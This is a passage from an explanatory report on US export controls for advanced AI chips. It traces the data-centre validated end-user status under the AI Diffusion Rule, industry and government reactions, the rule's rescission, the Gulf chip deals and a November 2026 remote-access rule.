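BIS could also revoke the status of a holder that had done nothing wrong if either government ended the arrangement on which the approval depended. By then the holder might have spent billions of dollars on chips. Supplement No. 10 did not provide a notice period or specify what would happen to chips already installed.

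BIS has withdrawn approvals under the older VEU programme for policy reasons. In 2025 it removed Intel's Dalian company and the Chinese chipmaking subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix from the list, according to its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*. In its announcement, BIS called the programme a loophole that gave foreign-owned factories an advantage over American-owned ones. It gave the companies 120 days to obtain ordinary licences and said it intended to approve licences for them to keep operating. The NVEU conditions did not guarantee a similar transition period or replacement licences.

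## How companies and governments reacted, and how the rule was withdrawn

Public debate over the AI Diffusion Rule was mostly about the tiers and the country caps, which NVEU status would have softened. Critics raised three objections that bear directly on the status: that it put Tier 2 operators at a disadvantage to American cloud companies, that its conditions cost too much, and that the rule would push buyers towards Chinese chips.

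### Critics and supporters

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" on the day BIS released it and accused the Biden administration of trying to rig the market. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, had attacked a draft the week before, predicting that it would give most of the world market to Chinese companies. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained that the government had rushed out a major change days before a new president took office, without properly consulting the industry. Nvidia and Oracle both stood to lose sales, which is a reason to check their predictions.

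Microsoft's position was more mixed. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January 2025 that the company was confident it could meet the rule's security standards. In February he asked the new Trump administration to keep those standards but drop the numerical limits. This would have preserved much of what the rule required of NVEUs but removed the main reason for a company to seek that status.

The European Commission objected because 17 of the EU's 27 member states were in Tier 2. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also protested his country's treatment. A Polish company could have avoided Poland's cap by applying for NVEU status, but it would have had to accept conditions that a German competitor building in Germany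 did not face.

The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025), it proposed letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments. It also proposed that BIS lower the quantity allowed under the small-order exception, so that more small buyers would need ordinary licences or validated status. Anthropic argued that smugglers were already getting chips into China, and gave examples involving fake baby bumps and live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive equipment. But prosecutors in the 2026 Super Micro case allege that whole servers were smuggled, which would mean that size was not much of an obstacle.

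### American cloud companies and their Tier 2 competitors

The rule often allowed a local company more chips than a UVEU could place in the same country, because only a UVEU with a very large stock of chips worldwide could have exceeded the NVEU limit there. However, the companies most likely to have such a stock were the largest American cloud providers, the competitors a Tier 2 operator had most reason to fear.

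The terms were a bigger disadvantage. Unlike an American company, a Tier 2 operator could not get a single approval covering many countries, and the storage condition on model weights would have sent some of its customers to Tier 1 competitors. Better security would not have removed either restriction, because BIS based both on where a company was headquartered.

The distinction has a security rationale, because American authorities can put more pressure on a company based in Seattle than on one based in Abu Dhabi, even if both run equally secure data centers. But it also protected American cloud companies from competition in the most valuable part of the market, so Tier 2 operators had a fair complaint.

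### The cost of the conditions

A rough calculation shows who would have found the conditions expensive, assuming an H100 cost $30,000 and an operator spent $20 million on compliance.

- An operator filling the first NVEU limit of 40,000 H100s would have spent $1.2 billion on chips, so compliance would have added less than 2 per cent.
- An operator buying 2,000 H100s would have spent $60 million on chips, so compliance would have added a third.

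Cost was therefore a weak objection to the status, which was designed for large data centres. It was a good reason for small operators not to apply, but they could use an ordinary licence or the small-order exception instead.

Smith's confidence is consistent with this, but Microsoft was unusually well prepared because it already sold cloud services to the US government under FedRAMP High, the security standard BIS chose. An Indonesian telecoms company would have had to build much of the required security system from scratch.

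Some conditions were hard to meet at any price, especially those that depended on an operator's owners or its government.

### Chinese chips as an alternative

Glueck, Neuffer and Smith all warned that the rule would help Chinese competitors. A buyer who cannot get enough Nvidia chips may try Huawei's, and switching back is expensive once the buyer's engineers have adapted their software. A shortage of a few years could therefore lose American companies a customer for much longer.

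Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND argued in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that China could not export many AI chips in the short term, because its production was limited and its own companies wanted the output. He added that American leverage would shrink as Chinese production grew.

Evidence for the short-term part of his argument came from Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS when it abandoned the rule. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Huawei's leading chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Even if Huawei had made only that model, its total output for the year would have been:

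- TPP per chip: 800 × 16 = 12,800
- TPP for 200,000 chips: 200,000 × 12,800 = 2.56 billion

A single NVEU could have had 2.69 billion TPP in one country by the second quarter of 2026. No Chinese supplier could have replaced Nvidia on a large scale for Tier 2 buyers in 2025.

The objection is stronger for later years. Kessler himself warned Congress not to take too much comfort from the figure, because China was investing heavily in production. The NVEU limit was not set to rise after early 2027, so an operator planning further ahead had reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve, though the supply-chain condition would have made that difficult.

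### The announcement of May 2025

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. The administration's reasons were largely those the critics had given. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

On the same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export controls. It was dropping the limits on American chips while discouraging buyers from choosing the main Chinese alternative.

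The announcement did not change the regulations. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said it would publish a formal notice, but gave no date. Baker McKenzie concluded in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that, for practical purposes, the announcement appeared to restore the controls that applied before the rule. Operators in India or Poland could then import advanced chips without a licence, as in 2024, and no longer needed NVEU status. Operators in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates still needed a licence under the older controls.

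### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

BIS took a year and a half to publish formal notice of the withdrawal. The Federal Register (2025) entry for the original rule linked to a planned measure called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but BIS eventually withdrew the rule through a different one with a wider purpose.

The NVEU provisions remained in the published regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's copy of Part 748, current to 17 May 2026, still contained the full schedule of limits and the address for applications. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Part 748 Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, still listed the data centre guidelines in July, as did a commercial copy, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, in late August. On paper, the NVEU limit rose from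 120,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, nearly a year after BIS had abandoned the rule.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that parts of the Diffusion Rule had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. Companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied.

### Whether anyone held the status

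No company is known to have held NVEU status, and probably none did. BIS was supposed to add each holder to the public list in Supplement No. 7. The 17 May 2026 copy of that list had five companies: the Chinese operations of AMD, Applied Materials and Lam Research, a Boeing venture in Tianjin, and a General Electric company in India. All five held the older, general form of VEU approval.

The list is not complete proof, because Section 748.15 let a new NVEU use its approval letter before BIS updated the list, so a company could have held the status without appearing there. But a company approved before May 2025 would have had to be missing from the list for at least a year, even though BIS amended the list during that time to remove the chipmaking plants in China. After May 2025, BIS had little reason to approve anyone under a rule it was withdrawing. The number of companies that applied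 is unknown.

### Chip deals with the Gulf states

The Trump administration began negotiating with individual countries as soon as it dropped the rule. On 13 May 2025, while President Trump was visiting Riyadh, Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, with a first order of 18,000 GB300 chips. Two days later the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would largely operate.

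Some of the terms resembled the rule the administration had just abandoned. The UAE promised to strengthen its protections against diversion, as a host government might have done to support an NVEU application. It also promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. This second promise served a similar purpose to the rule's requirement that an American UVEU keep half its computing power at home.

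The quantities were negotiable, however. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Even if G42's chips were only as fast as a B200, two years' supply would have totaled 7.2 billion TPP (200,000 × 36,000), well above the 2027 NVEU limit of 5.06 billion.

The first approvals for Gulf companies were smaller and slower. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Nvidia gives the chip's peak speed as about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second:

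- TPP per chip: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000
- TPP for 35,000 chips: 35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents

Each approval was therefore about a third higher than the NVEU limit for that quarter, but lower than the limit from April 2026. G42's approval alone was more than the UAE could have received under ordinary licences for all of 2025 to 2027, even if BIS had doubled its allocation. The negotiated deals gave these two companies roughly what NVEU status might have given them, about six months after the rule would have come into force.

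Microsoft got chips for its own data centres in the UAE sooner than local companies did. It said in November 2025 that it had received the licences in September. American companies could still have an advantage over local ones without a formal system of tiers.

A company would have known its limit for the next three years and most of the conditions before it applied for NVEU status. A country negotiating with Washington knew neither, but it could offer things the rule did not consider, such as investment. Negotiation therefore favoured rich countries with something to trade, while a small operator in Kenya was unlikely to get presidential attention.

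### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, which was mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. In its summary, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

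According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept the exception for chips that companies are developing or manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of its controls over chips made abroad with American technology.

What happened to the original data centre programme of October 2024 is less certain. The late 2024 version of BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* had a single data centre approval alongside the general one. Undoing only the January 2025 changes would have restored that approval. But Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, says that BIS removed the data centre framework from section 748.15 altogether. Gayed's article is an investment newsletter, so a company hoping to use the 2024 approval would need to check the amended section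 itself.

BIS also replaced the worldwide licence requirement with a narrower one. It restored the older licence requirements, which cover the Gulf states among others, and added five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the exporter files reports, which Gayed says are monthly.

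This exemption covers companies from fewer countries than UVEU status did. A Japanese or British cloud company could have become a UVEU and built in Malaysia under a single approval. Under the new rule it needs a licence, as a Malaysian company does, while an American competitor does not.

The main new restriction applies to data centres everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Tier 3. This is a small amount:

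12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100-equivalents

BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. An operator also needs a licence to give a Chinese company access above the limit to chips it first imported for another customer. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts on social media. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

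The new limit closes a long-standing gap. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them abroad.

### What remained of the NVEU system

The withdrawal removed the fixed limits, along with the country allocations that had made NVEU status valuable. The status's main benefit was that a single approval covered many shipments. American companies in the five new licence countries now get a similar benefit from an exemption that requires no application. Foreign companies there need ordinary licences again, unless BIS kept the 2024 programme. Operators in India, Poland and other countries outside the licence groups no longer need approval for ordinary purchases.

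Checks on Chinese involvement remained and in some ways became stricter. Under the new rule, chip exporters and data centres everywhere, not only approved operators, must investigate whether customers have direct or indirect owners in Tier 3. The limit on remote access also covers most kinds of computing, whereas the NVEU conditions on renting out computing power mainly covered prohibited uses and the training of the most advanced models.

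BIS did not introduce a general requirement for large foreign data centres to meet security standards equivalent to the detailed NVEU ones. It can still attach such conditions to individual licences, as the Commerce Department did for G42 and Humain. The restrictions on storing model weights abroad ended with the control on model weights, so an Indian company can now run a closed American model in its own data centre if the developer agrees.

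BIS also changed how it pressures host governments. Under the NVEU system, a government could help its companies by giving assurances about the safe use of chips. In the new rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.
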